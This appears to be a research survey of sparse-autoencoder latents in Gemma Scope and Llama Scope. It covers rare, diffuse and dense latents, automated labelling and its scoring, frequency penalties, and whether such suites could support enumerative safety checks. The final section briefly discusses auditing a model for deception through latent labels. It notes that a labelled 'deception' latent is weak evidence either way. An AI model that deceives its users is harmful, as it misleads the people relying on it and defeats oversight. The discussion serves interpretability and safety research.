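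Even 15 activations are hardly enough to label and test a latent. According to Wang and colleagues' study of interpretability and utility, SAEBench's procedure uses 19 windows in which the latent is active, so a latent just above the cutoff can't fill all 19 with different examples.

A skipped latent has no score, so it doesn't count as a failure. Suppose a run skips 30% of an SAE's latents and finds that 10% of the others lack a usable explanation. The reported failure rate is 10%, but 37% of all the SAE's latents have no usable explanation so far.

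### Evidence for rare concepts

Wide SAEs learn some narrow concepts that smaller ones lack. He et al. found a latent in a 128K-wide SAE at layer 15 that fires only on Brexit, while the most similar latent in the 32K-wide SAE covers historical movements in general. Templeton et al. also linked rare concepts to wide dictionaries. If an SAE needs more latents to represent rarer concepts, some of the latents that fire least often in a wide SAE should be meaningful. But Brexit is a common topic in recent web text, so this example is weak evidence about latents that fire once per million tokens.

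### Evidence for failed training

*Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (Nanda, 2023) describes an SAE with 16,384 latents trained on the MLP neurons of a one-layer language model. None of the latents were dead, but about 60% fired on fewer than one token in 10,000.

Almost all of these ultra-rare latents had nearly the same encoder direction. For 97.5% of them, the cosine similarity with the group's average was above 0.95, and Nanda found one input on which 95% of them fired. But their decoder directions varied widely. The text that activated them most strongly showed little pattern, and small edits that didn't seem to affect its meaning lowered the activation. With the latents removed, the SAE's reconstruction still preserved 91% of the model's performance, down from 92%.

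A second SAE, trained with another seed, learned nearly the same shared direction (cosine similarity 0.96). Nanda took this as a sign that the direction reflects something real in the model. A commenter on the post suggested instead that the latents are slowly dying. A latent that doesn't help the SAE does the least harm if it fires as rarely as possible, so training pushes all such latents towards whichever direction the activations almost never point in. That direction depends on the activations, so it would recur across seeds without representing any concept. This would also explain why a new cluster formed in another direction when Nanda prevented the SAE from using the first one.

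In Nanda's run, the latents fired more often late in training. This counts against the commenter's explanation that they were dying, since dying latents should fire less and less often. But the evidence is not conclusive, because Nanda had been giving the latents that fired least often new weights every 120 million tokens.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) also points towards failed training. It tests SAEs on artificial data, and many latents that its training code classed as dead still fired occasionally. These latents were most common in very sparse SAEs, even when training included an auxiliary loss. The paper suggests that these SAEs had settled into poor solutions that were hard to escape with further training.

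It is unclear how much of this applies to Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, which use different activation functions and much larger models. No one seems to have checked either suite for a cluster like Nanda's. One could do so by comparing the encoder weights of the rarest latents.

A latent can also represent a real concept but be badly trained. One that fires once per 10 million tokens would fire only about 400 times in a training run of 4 billion tokens, which may be too few to learn accurate weights.

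### Labelling a latent by its effect

A latent's decoder direction is available even if no one has seen the latent fire. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used it in two ways. VocabProj is a form of vocabulary projection, the method used to identify the alphabet latents. In VocabProj, a language model writes a description of the latent based on the 50 tokens the latent promotes most and the 50 it suppresses most. TokenChange artificially switches the latent on while the model processes 32 random prompts, and records which tokens' scores change most on average. Both methods take far less computation than searching a large sample for activating text.

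Labels of this kind describe a latent's effect better than they predict when it fires. To test how well labels describe effects, Gur-Arieh and colleagues asked a language model to match each label to one of three sets of text, only one of which was generated with that latent strengthened. For residual-stream latents in Gemma 2 2B, the model chose the right set 57% of the time with VocabProj labels and 49% with ordinary labels, compared with 33% for guessing.

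To test each label, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the latent and five that shouldn't. A label passed if the first five produced a higher average activation. In a small comparison, VocabProj labels passed for 41% of Gemma Scope latents but only 14% of Llama Scope latents. In a separate sample, labels based on activating text passed for 52% of Gemma Scope latents and 47% of Llama Scope latents. VocabProj may do worse on Llama because the model has separate input and output embedding matrices.

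### Can a dead latent be revived?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then took 1,850 latents in Gemma 2 2B that were dead according to Neuronpedia. For each one, they had Gemini write 150 sentences from the output-based descriptions. They also built about 1,450 strings from the tokens the two methods had identified. They counted a latent as revived if any of these prompts activated it. The prompts revived 491 residual-stream latents (62%) and 85 MLP latents (9.1%).

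So "dead" on Neuronpedia often means only that the sample contained nothing that activates the latent. But the experiment is much weaker evidence that the revived latents represent rare concepts. Of the 576 revived latents, 73% fired on a prompt made up of the BOS token and one other token. These inputs are unusual, because Gemma Scope's training left out BOS activations and a token directly after BOS has almost no context. If the count included firings on BOS itself, a latent that responds to BOS would count as revived on any prompt.

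The sentences that Gemini wrote are more like ordinary text, and they activated only 70 latents, about 4% of the sample. One was latent 64628 at layer 23, which VocabProj labelled as being about gaming. It fired on a line about player agency and branching narratives. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues strengthened the latent, the model wrote about games and players, so the label fits its effect. But the latent had not fired on any of 3.2 million tokens of general text, which almost certainly included some about games, so "gaming" is far too broad to predict when it fires.

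Output-based labels could be even more misleading for a cluster like Nanda's. The latents there have different decoder directions, so they could get thousands of different labels even though they respond to nearly the same inputs.

The revival experiment would be more informative with a control that tests each dead latent on prompts built from the tokens of another, randomly chosen latent. If those prompts revived nearly as many latents, most of the revivals would be due to the prompts' unusual form rather than to the descriptions.

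## Why do some latents of ordinary frequency show no pattern?

Diffuse latents fire often enough to provide plenty of examples, but the examples seem to have nothing in common. Sometimes even the strongest examples look unrelated, and sometimes they share a clear theme that disappears at weaker activations. The Llama Scope paper graded only the strongest examples, so it could not detect when a theme disappeared.

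### A theme that seems to dissolve

For latent 293, a food latent in the 131K-wide SAE at layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues got a sensible label from the strongest examples but a confused one from examples across the whole activation range. Someone who saw only the confused label would probably think the latent was diffuse.

But the food theme also appears in the weaker examples, and the labelling model missed it. If Paulo and colleagues used their standard test, the food label's detection score of 0.89 means 178 correct answers out of 200. The test uses 100 silent snippets and 100 active ones, with ten of the active snippets from each tenth of the latent's activation range. At most 100 correct answers can come from the silent snippets, so at least 78 came from active ones, and at least 68 of those were outside the strongest tenth.

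The weaker examples of the "buffer" latent (209 at layer 8) share the spelling "buff" with the strongest ones but not the meaning, so a reader who looks only for topics would miss the pattern.

### Five possible causes

A latent can look diffuse for at least five reasons, and each predicts something different.

| Possible cause | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Several unrelated concepts share the latent | The examples sort into a few groups, and new text about any of them activates the latent |
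| The latent covers an arbitrary part of a concept | Another latent with a similar direction fires on the missing cases |
| The latent is noise that helps reconstruction | Its examples look no more alike than random text at any strength, and SAEs with other seeds have no similar latent |
| The concept is real, but people have no word for it | People can recognize new examples but can't write a label that works |
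| The labelling model missed a pattern | Another label predicts the latent's firing well on new text |

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, use four scores to separate some of these causes. Clarity measures whether text written to fit the label activates the latent more than ordinary text does:

clarity = |2P − 1|

Here P is the probability that a passage written from the label gets a higher activation than a random ordinary passage. The score is 0 if the label makes no difference and 1 if it separates the two kinds of text perfectly. Responsiveness makes the same comparison between natural passages that express the labelled concept and natural passages that don't. Purity measures whether strong activations occur only for that concept, and faithfulness measures whether changing the activation makes the model write about it.

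Puri and colleagues tested ordinary neurons as well as Gemma Scope latents from layer 20. In one of their examples, a unit that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" had the label "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high, but clarity was low because the label was too broad, and text about belts in general doesn't activate the unit. Another unit had a label that fitted its main concept but a low purity score, which they take as a sign that it responds to several concepts.

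Some latents may show no pattern because they encode concepts we have no word for, but this is the hardest explanation to demonstrate. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) added adjectives to nouns, such as "yellow" to "shovel". Typically, 20% to 60% of the latents active on the noun switched off, even though the noun still applied. These latents had slightly lower label scores than those that stayed on. Bolik and colleagues suggest that some of them may encode properties that matter for the model's later computation but are hard to put into words. They call the evidence weak, and noisy latents would probably produce the same result. Their main experiments used Gemma 3 270M, which is much smaller than the models Gemma Scope covers.

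### Is the SAE or the labelling model at fault?

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, tried to answer this question for every latent in the 16,384-wide SAE at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. For each latent they collected 20 examples, five from each quarter of its activation range, and three labels, written by Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They scored every label using detection, fuzzing, and an embedding score, which measures whether the label is closer in meaning to text where the latent fires than to other text.

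Three researchers experienced with SAEs then reviewed the latents in separate sessions of about two hours. They first compared pairs of latents with similar directions, looking for concepts split at an arbitrary boundary. Next they judged whether the labels fitted the examples. When the labels didn't fit, they decided whether the labelling models had missed a pattern or there was none. A classifier trained on their decisions sorted the remaining latents.

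| Category | Source of failure | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | None | 51% | 46% | 45% |
| Incoherent splitting | SAE | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Missed syntax (such as a shared word part) | Labelling model | 0.4% | 7.2% | 5.0% |
| Missed context (such as a shared topic or tone) | Labelling model | 4.5% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Noisy activation (no coherent pattern) | SAE | 43% | 45% | 46% |

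On these figures, the labelling models caused only 10% to 16% of the failures. But the 43% to 46% for noisy activation is a poor estimate of how many latents have no pattern. Each reviewer assigned a final category to only 85 to 106 latents by hand, and put 18% to 24% of those in the noisy category. The classifier categorised the rest. The hand-labelled latents weren't a random sample either, because the system selected ambiguous cases for review.

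Kim and colleagues checked the results against 233 latents that one of them had categorized more slowly, with help from Claude Opus 4.8. They used macro-F1, which gives each category equal weight and is 1 for perfect agreement. The reviewers' labels scored 0.60 to 0.65, but the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29. The nearly even split between explained and unexplained latents may also result partly from the method. The system automatically marked latents with low label scores for revision, and Kim and colleagues set the default cutoff partly to keep the two groups roughly equal.

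Using only cutoffs on automatic scores, Kim and colleagues classified 58% of the noisy latents in the reference set as well explained. So a latent's label can get a passing score even when someone who reads the latent's examples closely finds no pattern.

"Noisy" is a judgement based on 20 examples, and it can be wrong. One reviewer read the suggested label "missing" for latent 10361, found few examples that fitted, and marked the label as inadequate. On a second look, the reviewer noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted the label. Kim and colleagues think that seeing the label first may have influenced this reviewer. If so, the second verdict is also open to doubt. They also note that latents with several meanings, and latents best described by their effect on the output, may deserve their own categories. Both can currently be classed as noisy.

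Incoherent splitting was rare, but it is easy to miss because each latent looks fine on its own. Latent 13143 fires on words that start with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which has its own latent, 13256. A label about words starting with "sta" would fit all the examples for 13143 but be wrong for "state".

### Finding the odd one out

Intruder detection tests whether a latent's examples belong together without needing a written label. Paulo and Belrose show a judge five snippets of 32 tokens each and ask it to find the intruder, the one in which the latent doesn't fire. In the other four, the latent fires at similar strengths. They highlight the tokens it fires on, and a similar number of random tokens in the intruder. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

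Paulo and Belrose judged 56 latents themselves and were right 65% of the time. If they guessed whenever they didn't recognize the pattern, they recognized it in about 56% of trials. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%, close to chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranked the latents much as the human scores did (rank correlation 0.85) but were usually lower. This suggests that Claude wasn't relying on patterns too convoluted for people to see.

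Both humans and language models were more accurate on the strongest examples, where human accuracy rose to 78%. For the most interpretable latents, accuracy stayed above 75% even at the weakest activations, but it fell more sharply for other latents. It therefore seems that only some latents lose their theme at weaker activations.

These results come from SAEs on the MLP outputs of SmolLM2 135M, a model far smaller than Gemma 2 9B or Llama-3.1-8B, so the one-in-seven rate can't be assumed to apply to Gemma Scope or Llama Scope.

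Latents with two meanings can also score surprisingly well on the test. Suppose a latent fires equally often on two unrelated concepts, and a perfect judge recognizes both. If the four active snippets split two and two, the intruder is the only snippet that doesn't match another. If they split three and one, two snippets have no match, and the judge has to guess between them. The table gives the expected accuracy for different numbers of equally common concepts, assuming the intruder fits none of them.

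| Unrelated concepts in the latent | Expected accuracy of a perfect judge |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 10 | 29% |

A latent with two meanings could therefore beat the human average of 65%, while one with ten would look almost like noise. High accuracy with a poor label score would suggest a pattern that the label missed or couldn't express. Low accuracy could mean either noise or a long list of separate concepts.

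The judge can also succeed or fail for the wrong reasons. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) applied the test to a model that predicts protein structures. Only 17 of 141 latents passed, and a simple rule that compared the highlighted amino acids passed 16 of those 17. So the judge, a language model, may have relied on little beyond which amino acids appeared. One latent failed with 42% accuracy, below the pass mark of 50%, but it fired disproportionately at known zinc-binding sites. Text offers more cues than protein sequences do, but a judge of text could similarly rely on repeated words.

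A useful next step would be to run intruder detection on the latents that Kim and colleagues classed as noisy. If many of them scored well, the SAE would be a smaller part of the reason these latents seem to lack a pattern.

### Second meanings that label scores miss

A latent can also have a good label and an unrelated second meaning. Suppose 90% of a latent's firings are on mentions of Socrates and 10% are on mentions of Los Angeles. A label that mentions only Socrates would miss ten of 100 active snippets but could still score 0.95 on a balanced detection test. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes a related problem, hidden polysemanticity, in which each of an SAE's latents seems to have one meaning because the usual average gives little weight to the latents that contribute most.

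The study measures a latent's contribution by its dominance, which is its share of the total activation on a token:

ρ_i(x) = f_i(x) / Σ_j f_j(x)

It averages this share over many tokens and sorts each SAE's latents into four equal groups by that average. A language model then gets a latent's label and three snippets, with low, medium and high activation, and has to rank the snippets by activation. A random ranking is right one time in six.

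Across more than 600 SAEs, the most dominant quarter of latents averaged 61.8% correct orderings, compared with 64.1% for the other three quarters. It did worse in 65% of the SAEs. The gap persisted among latents with similar firing frequencies, so dense latents alone probably don't explain it.

The difference is small and doesn't directly measure how many meanings a latent has. A label such as "food" can be correct without predicting which passage about food will activate the latent most. In a separate test on artificial data, where the true concepts were known, dominant latents were also less likely to match a single concept. That supports the interpretation, but artificial data may be simpler than a language model's activations.

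The result also depends on the type of SAE. For TopK SAEs, the most dominant quarter scored about five percentage points lower than the rest. JumpReLU SAEs showed no significant gap, possibly because of their high L0, according to the study. Llama Scope was trained with TopK, so its latents may be more affected than Gemma Scope's. But the averages cover SAEs for several models, including GPT-2 and Pythia, and don't measure the problem in either suite.

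### How much could better labels fix?

Labelling from the whole range of activation helps some latents a lot, but the typical latent gains less than the "buffer" example might suggest. In the comparison by Paulo and colleagues, labels written from the strongest examples had a median detection score of 0.72, against 0.74 for labels written from examples at every level. The corresponding fuzzing scores were 0.73 and 0.77. Labelling from the strongest examples is still common. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), for example, ranks a latent's examples by their highest activation and keeps up to 12.

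Having a better labeller read the same snippets doesn't seem to help much either. Labels by Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and people had median detection scores of 0.74, 0.75 and 0.74, and about a quarter of the labels in each group scored 0.65 or less. People did somewhat better on simulation (0.36, against about 0.30 for the two models), but they labelled only 100 latents. Today's much stronger language models may notice patterns that people and the older models missed. Still, since people and two quite different models scored about the same on detection, the snippets themselves are probably part of the problem.

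Methods that collect new evidence seem more promising. In *SAGE* (2025), one language model proposes labels, a second writes text to test them, a third examines how the latent responds, and a fourth decides whether to accept, reject or revise each label. This could quickly show that a label such as "belt" is wrong, because the test text wouldn't activate the latent. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a similar case, latent 1943, which Neuronpedia labelled as web development instructions. Text written from that label didn't activate the latent at all, but text written from a new label about the programming language Dart activated it strongly. Such cases show that some apparent failures of the SAE are labelling failures, but they were selected as illustrations, so they don't show how common the problem is.

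Other latents need to be described by their effect on the output. Latent 157 at layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words associated with reputation, but the text it fires on has no simple description, and its label scored only 0.6 on detection. Paulo and colleagues found that the effects of latents with low fuzzing scores tended to be slightly easier to describe. Labels based on effects could therefore explain some latents that now look diffuse, though they might not predict when those latents fire.

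Better labelling could probably fix more than the 10% to 16% of failures that Kim and colleagues attribute to the labelling models, because their noisy category may include latents with several describable meanings or a clear effect on the output. Better labelling can't explain latents that are only noise, and no one has measured what share of the noisy category they make up.

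## Does training without dense latents remove what they carried?

Researchers can train SAEs so that hard-to-label latents don't form, instead of looking for better labels. A small change to the training loss eliminates nearly all dense latents, and Gemma Scope 2 seems to have none in its residual-stream SAEs. But the language model's activations stay the same, so the SAE must reconstruct the information the dense latents carried in some other way or lose it. Much of it probably survives in latents that activate less often, though no one seems to have tested this directly.

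### A penalty that grows with frequency

The standard JumpReLU penalty depends only on the average firing frequency, so it doesn't discourage dense latents in particular. Smith and colleagues replaced it with

λ Σ p_i (1 + p_i/p_0)

where p_i is the firing frequency of latent i and p_0 is a constant. For a latent that fires much less often than p_0, the bracket is close to 1 and the penalty hardly changes. Well above p_0, the penalty grows with the square of the frequency.

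As a result, dividing a dense latent into several rarer ones lowers the penalty. The table shows the penalty, in units of λ, for latents that together add 0.5 to L0.

| Number of latents | Frequency of each | Standard penalty | New penalty, p_0 = 0.1 | New penalty, p_0 = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 3.0 | 25.5 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.5 | 1.75 | 13.0 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.5 | 0.75 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 1% | 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.0 |

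An arbitrary division reduces the penalty as much as a meaningful one does, provided that the new latents reconstruct the activations equally well.

The SAE can also keep the latent and raise its threshold. Activations just above the threshold have to reduce the reconstruction error by λ(1 + 2p_i/p_0) on average, instead of by λ. If p_0 is 0.1, the required reduction is 1.1λ for a latent that fires on 0.5% of tokens but 11λ for one that fires on half of them. A dense latent therefore loses its weaker activations unless they reduce the error a lot.

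Smith and colleagues also considered penalizing only the square of the frequency, which would avoid the extra constant. But this penalizes rare latents very little, so the SAE would end up with few latents at either extreme. The version they chose mostly preserves the lower end of the frequency distribution.

### What happened in Gemma 2 9B

Smith and colleagues trained 131K-wide SAEs from scratch on layer 20 of the chat-tuned Gemma 2 9B, using instruction-tuning data. They tried p_0 values of 0.1 and 0.01, and compared the results with standard JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs.

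The new penalty largely eliminated dense latents. The rest of the frequency distribution changed little, particularly with a p_0 of 0.1. Reconstruction was slightly worse than for standard JumpReLU SAEs at the same L0, but compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs.

The effect on labels was less clear. A language model used each label to estimate the latent's peak activation in each of a set of passages, and the label's score was the rank correlation between these estimates and the actual peaks. Gated and TopK SAEs scored slightly higher on the uniform average. With frequency weighting, SAEs trained with the new penalty tended to beat standard JumpReLU SAEs, although Gated SAEs scored best when L0 was low.

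Beyond a certain L0, the frequency-weighted scores of the SAEs with the new penalty rose as more latents became active, while scores for the other designs fell. Smith and colleagues had no good explanation for this and did not investigate further.

### What happened in Gemma Scope 2

McDougall and colleagues used a variant of this method for Gemma Scope 2. Their main sparsity penalty grows with the squared difference between the number of active latents and a target, and a second penalty applies to latents that fire very often. They measured firing frequencies on 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, excluding special tokens. With an aggressive version of the second penalty, no latent fired on more than 10% of the tokens measured.

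If no latent can be active on more than 10% of tokens, the SAE needs at least ten latents to reconstruct a quantity present on every token. In the original Gemma Scope, one pair of opposite latents could be enough.

At four layers of Gemma 3 1B, McDougall and colleagues asked a language model to use each latent's label to pick out the sequences in which the latent fired. More frequent latents still scored slightly lower, so dense latents can't be the only reason why label scores fall with frequency. Some of the more frequent latents could be fragments of what would otherwise be dense latents, or broad categories may be harder to describe than narrow ones. The same scores for Gemma 3 SAEs trained without the second penalty would help, but the release doesn't include any.

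Gemma Scope 2 also trained its SAEs with a Matryoshka loss, which requires the first latents to give a reasonable reconstruction on their own. This favors putting frequent latents first, and McDougall and colleagues found that early latents fire much more often than later ones. The Matryoshka loss and the frequency penalty therefore have partly opposing effects, which makes it harder to attribute any property of the suite to the penalty.

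### The objection that the problem is only hidden

Smith and colleagues themselves raised the main objection, that the penalty might just split each dense latent into several rarer ones that are equally hard to interpret. They were also unsure whether dense latents should be removed, since some may represent something real that no one has yet interpreted. If others are flaws, a penalty on frequency alone would apply to both kinds.

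The commenter who suggested that dense latents might span a dense subspace of the model argued that splitting these latents could take the SAE further from the model's real features even while label scores improve. The commenter also called the penalty ad hoc, saying that the standard penalty at least relates to describing activations as briefly as possible, while there was no comparable reason to care about the spread of firing frequencies.

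In one reply, the team agreed that something like this was "pretty plausible" and said they would have checked more carefully had they been continuing with SAE research. In another, they agreed that the penalty might have the wrong target, but defended ad hoc training methods in general, saying these often work well in machine learning if the evaluation measures what people care about. The commenter accepted this but doubted that label scores measure what people care about.

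That doubt seems to be the central issue, and Sun and colleagues side with the commenter. They think their finding that dense latents depend on a particular subspace challenges ad hoc penalties of this kind, and they would prefer SAEs that reserve some capacity for dense subspaces.

The frequency-weighted scores are some evidence against the simplest form of the objection. Suppose a latent that fires on 50% of tokens has a label score of 0.2, and training replaces it with ten latents that fire on 5% each and also score 0.2. The weighted average doesn't change, because the ten latents together have the same weight as the original. Since the average tended to rise, at least some of the replacement latents must have had better labels.

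But better labels don't necessarily explain what the dense latent carried. A JumpReLU latent fires above a threshold and has no upper limit, so the SAE can't simply assign weak values of a dense quantity to one latent and strong values to another, because both would fire on the strong values. To fire on different tokens, the new latents have to differ in some other way, such as topic. A latent that tracks distance from the start of the input might be replaced by several latents, such as one for the later parts of legal texts and another for the later parts of computer code. Labels such as "legal text" and "computer code" could score well without mentioning position, and readers wouldn't realize from them that the latents are related.

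### Where the information could go

What dense latents carried can move into less frequent latents. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that an SAE can spread a single direction over dozens of latents. They trained TopK SAEs on the middle layers of ten language models, including Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, and looked for latents partly aligned with the first principal component. Each SAE had between 38 and 106 such latents, which they call tiles. At most 2.6% of a model's tiles had a close match in an SAE trained with another seed.

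Tiles can also be hard to label. They dominate the list of latents with the largest effect on Pythia-1.4B's predictions. With one pair of labelling and scoring models, labels for the top 100 latents on that list had an average AUC of 0.55, barely above chance. When Delisle and Tan removed the first principal component before training and added it back afterwards, the average for the top 100 was 0.73, but the same change lowered the scores for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 2B.

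Reconstruction error may barely change when a direction is divided among many latents. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on the total strength of the activations to their GPT-2 SAEs, the number of partly aligned latents rose from 65 to 1,307, but the error outside the first principal component changed by less than 1%. These latents were also much more stable across seeds, so dividing a direction doesn't always make the resulting latents arbitrary.

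None of these SAEs had a frequency penalty, so the tiles have a different cause. The tiles often fire together, and the parts of them that point away from the principal component cancel out. A frequency penalty instead favors latents that fire on different tokens. The experiments show that an SAE can divide a direction into tiles, but not that Gemma Scope 2 does so.

An SAE trained without dense latents may carry their information in the decoder directions of its other latents, without needing new ones. For example, if legal texts usually have a certain value along a dense direction, the latent for legal text can include that value in its own decoder direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that SAEs mix correlated features in this way when L0 is too low, and a limit on firing frequency might have a similar effect. The reconstruction would then contain the typical value for legal text,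 but not how that value varies between legal passages.

The decoder's bias term can make up for the average of a dense quantity, but it is the same for every token, so it can't carry information about a particular one. Suppose a quantity has a constant strength when present and is zero otherwise, and the SAE has no latent for it. The best bias removes 90% of the resulting squared error if the quantity is present on 90% of tokens, but only 30% if it is present on 30%. The bias doesn't help with a quantity that varies evenly around zero, which is what an opposite pair of latents often seems to represent.

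The slightly worse reconstruction in Gemma 2 9B suggests that some of what the dense latents carried went into the reconstruction error. The loss might be larger than this small change implies, because the comparison is at the same L0. If 20 dense latents are active on a typical token and training eliminates them, 20 other latents can be active instead. These may improve the reconstruction along other directions and hide the loss along the dense ones.

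Delisle and Tan provide some indirect evidence on Gemma Scope 2. They measured the share of variance that released SAEs fail to reconstruct, first for the whole activation and then for the part outside the first principal component. The second figure was typically 2.1 times the first in Gemma Scope 2, compared with 1.02 to 1.05 times in Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. A ratio above 1 means that the SAE reconstructs the first principal component better than the rest of the activation. So although Gemma Scope 2 apparently has no dense latents, its SAEs reconstruct most of the information, at least along this direction.

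It's unclear how much this tells us about dense information, though. Delisle and Tan trace the large variance along the first principal component to massive activations, which are extreme values on a few tokens. An SAE could reconstruct those with latents that rarely fire. The suites also use different language models, so the higher ratio may be unrelated to the frequency penalty.

**Into a skip connection.** Gemma Scope 2 offers its transcoders in two versions, one of which has an extra term:

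ŷ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec + W_skip x

The matrix W_skip acts directly on the MLP's input x, without any latents. If part of the MLP's output depends linearly on a dense quantity such as position, W_skip can reproduce that part on every token without making the latents less sparse. That part would then have no latent to label. McDougall and colleagues found that skip connections improved reconstruction at a given L0 and, on an example prompt, reduced the number of latents needed to account for a given share of the influence on the model's prediction. This makes the remaining latents easier to study, but it moves part of the computation into a matrix that no one has labelled. The suite's ordinary SAEs have no skip connection, so this can't explain what happened to their dense latents.

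### A test that would settle it

No published study of Gemma Scope 2 seems to have traced dense information through these routes. Even ordinary feature splitting is largely unmeasured. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses one of the suite's SAEs to study the assistant persona of Gemma 3 4B. It found no measurement of splitting for that SAE and assumed that each feature is divided among two or three latents. For some tokens, it therefore kept only latents that fired in at least 40% of samples. If training had divided a dense feature evenly among ten latents, each would fire in about 10% of samples, and the study would discard them all.

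A direct test would train two sets of SAEs on the same activations, with the same width and L0, and apply the frequency penalty to only one set. Gemma 2 2B would be a good choice because researchers already know what some of its dense latents represent. One of these things is position, which is especially convenient because its true value is known at every token. One would train linear probes to predict position from the original activations and from each SAE's reconstructions. Smith and colleagues made a similar comparison for harmful requests. Probes trained on Gemma Scope's reconstructions did worse on new kinds of prompts than those trained on the activations, which suggests that the SAEs had discarded relevant information.

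A probe can succeed with very little information about position, so one would also need to measure how much of the variation along the dense directions each SAE reconstructs.

The next step would be to find the latents that replace each dense latent. *MetaSAEs* (2026) suggests how to tell whether a latent has split or only become narrower. A latent from one SAE that has split should often fire together with several latents in the other SAE, while one that has only narrowed should have one main counterpart.

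The correlations would be low even if sparser latents replaced a dense latent exactly. Suppose a dense latent fires on half of all tokens, and ten latents that each fire on a different 5% replace it. The dense latent's firing has a correlation of only 0.23 with that of any one replacement, so one would also have to check what share of its firings the ten cover together.

| Where the information went | What the test should find |
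|---|---|
| Meaningful, less frequent latents | The reconstruction predicts position as well as before, and the replacements recur across seeds and have labels that work |
| Opaque fragments | The reconstruction predicts position as well as before, but the labels fail or don't mention position |
| Directions of other latents | The reconstruction predicts position somewhat less well, and no particular group of latents replaces the dense one |
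| Reconstruction error | The reconstruction predicts position much less well, and most of the variation along the dense directions is in the error |

Gemma Scope 2 includes versions of some SAEs trained with different seeds, so researchers could already check whether the latents most closely related to position recur across seeds. They would have to train their own SAEs without the penalty.

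## Can a suite with unexplained latents count as an inventory of a model's concepts?

Some researchers have hoped to check a model's safety by listing all its features and making sure none is dangerous, an idea known as enumerative safety. This requires an inventory, meaning a complete list that people can read. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope aren't inventories in this sense, and labelling every latent correctly would not be enough to make them so.

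### Where the idea comes from

The idea comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), in which interpretability researchers at Anthropic trained small networks on artificial data to see when a network stores more features than it has dimensions. One network had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, it kept the two most important and dropped the others. When they were rare, it stored more of them, with some interference between them. Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks may be noisy simulations of much larger ones in which each feature has its own neuron. If that's right, a complete list of features exists in principle, namely the larger network's neurons. They also say it is very unclear how far their results generalize to real networks, and they discuss three definitions of "feature" without committing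 to any.

In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) connects such a list to safety. A claim like "this model will never lie" covers every possible input, whereas machine learning researchers usually measure average performance on a sample. A complete set of features "might give one a hook to enumerate over", so that researchers could say something about all of a model's behavior without testing every input. Olah calls this idea vague and highly speculative, and refers readers to *Toy Models of Superposition* for a fuller sketch.

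The Alignment Forum essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* traces the strategy to the same two texts. It argues that the strategy depends on a strong version of the hypothesis that models consist of features, and that this version is probably untrue. It acknowledges that many researchers have more nuanced views.

Lieberum and colleagues claim much less for Gemma Scope than a complete list of a model's concepts. They say SAEs could help prevent deception by autonomous agents if the approach succeeds, but they call SAEs an immature technique and say there is no consensus on how to measure the quality of an SAE or its latents. Smith and colleagues, several of whom worked on Gemma Scope, wrote in 2025 that current SAEs are far from capturing a canonical set of true concepts, and they weren't sure that such a set exists.

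### What an inventory would need

A suite would have to meet four conditions to count as an inventory:

- Coverage: the latents together capture everything in the activations that matters for the model's behavior.
- Single units: each latent stands for one thing, and not for an arbitrary mixture or fragment.
- Explanation: each latent has a usable explanation.
- Learned content: the explanation describes something the model learned, and not just a pattern that was already in the text.

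*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* proposes a similar list: a latent for every concept, one concept per latent, one latent per concept, no unused latents, and few active latents on any input. Duplicate and unused latents matter less for a safety check, because they waste a reader's time but don't hide any concepts.

The study also explains why adding latents doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If an SAE has fewer latents than the model has concepts, some concepts are missing or have to share a latent. If it has more, some latents will be duplicates or will never fire. No one knows the right number for a language model or has a full list of its concepts to compare the latents with.

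Different kinds of unexplained latent threaten different conditions.

| Kind of latent | Condition most at risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | Single units | SAEs with different seeds find the same subspace but divide it differently, and context-binding latents may have no fixed meaning |
| Position | Explanation | A formula often works, but the usual labelling methods don't show token numbers |
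| First-token | Coverage | Neither suite's training included the BOS token, so its latents may reconstruct that activation badly |
| Near-dead | Explanation | There are too few examples to write or test a label |
| Diffuse | Single units | The latent may be a mixture of concepts, or noise |

Near-dead latents also raise doubts about coverage, because an even rarer concept may have no latent. Nothing in the table counts against the learned-content condition, which only concerns latents that already have an explanation.

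Even a few unexplained latents can leave a large gap in the inventory if they fire often. Across the SAEs in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, which have between 4,000 and 128,000 latents, the ten that fire most often account for a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and for more than 30% in some SAEs.

### Does a missing label mean a missing concept?

If a search of all of Gemma Scope's labels for "deception" found nothing, that would mainly show that the labels are incomplete. Gemma 2 almost certainly has the concept, because it learned from a huge amount of human writing and can follow a story about a con artist.

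Finding a latent labeled "deception" would be weak evidence that the model deceives its users. The latent may fire on stories about con artists and have no influence on whether the model is honest. Enumerative safety requires knowing whether anything inside the model would lead it to deceive someone, and a list of the topics its latents fire on isn't enough to establish that.

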